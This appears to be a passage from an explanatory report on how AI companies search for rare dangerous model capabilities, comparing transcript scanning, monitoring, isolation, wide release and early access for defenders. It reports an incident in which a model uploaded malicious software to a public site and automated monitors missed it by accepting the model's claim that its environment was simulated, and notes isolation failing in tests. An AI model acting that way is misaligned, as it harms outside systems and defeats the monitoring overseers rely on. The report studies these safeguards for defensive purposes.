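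Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts that it thought might involve internet access. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation group. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations and records from reinforcement learning. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed all of these. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

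The four incidents consisted of seven runs, about one transcript in 69 million, so a company can search for very rare events at this scale. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and its first scan still failed because it left out some relevant records. A new synthesis route has no sign as distinctive as a web address, since the names of its ingredients also appear in harmless conversations. If the second stage wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check.

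Automated reviewers can also accept a model's mistaken account of what it is doing. Anthropic later tested some new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public site, because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated.

Some safeguards can limit harm from a capability that nobody has recognised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research, monitoring them closely during internal use, and adding protections against misuse after release. Isolation can stop an agent from using an unexpected hacking ability on outside systems, but it does not reveal the ability. It can also fail, as it did in Anthropic's tests. Monitoring can add substantial computing overhead,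 which Constantin puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new system.

### Whether to rely on wide use

In a talk called *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry argued that some unknown unknowns will not occur to any group of people thinking in a room and come to light "only by seeing the creativity of the whole of humanity". Amodei made a similar argument in 2023, citing GPT-3, whose users found abilities that OpenAI had missed.

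Traditional industries became safer by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues explain why this may be a poor way to learn about the most severe hazards. A biological weapon made with AI could cause irreversible harm the first time it is used, and AI capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI partly accepts this point in its 2025 framework, under which new kinds of severe risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

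Wide use of a model may be the only way to find some abilities, but it may be too dangerous a way to find others. The danger depends largely on whether the first person to understand a discovery reports it or exploits it.

Having far more harmless users than malicious ones does not make it safe to rely on wide use to discover hazardous abilities. In a hypothetical example, one user in 100,000 is malicious and is 1,000 times as likely as a harmless user to bring out a particular hazardous ability. If malicious users always recognise the ability, but only 1% of the harmless users who bring it out do, the first person to recognise it is about equally likely to be harmless or malicious. Even if a harmless user reports the ability first, the company needs time to respond, and it cannot withdraw a model whose weights are public.

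A compromise is to give a model first to people who can defend against its abilities. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview to secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available, Carlini and colleagues explain. When they wrote, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. Early access helps only if defenders can finish their repairs before others have a comparable model.

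This approach delays the benefits for everyone else and gives the company much control over who can protect themselves early. Organisations outside the chosen group may run equally vulnerable systems. Secrecy about the findings also makes the company's claims harder to check, as with the cryptographic weaknesses for which Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods.

Limited release also greatly reduces the variety of users that makes wide use effective. Anthropic could choose suitable defenders because it already knew that Mythos was good at hacking. A company that did not know its model could plan hazardous syntheses would have no reason to include chemists in the group, and security engineers would be unlikely to ask the model for a synthesis route.
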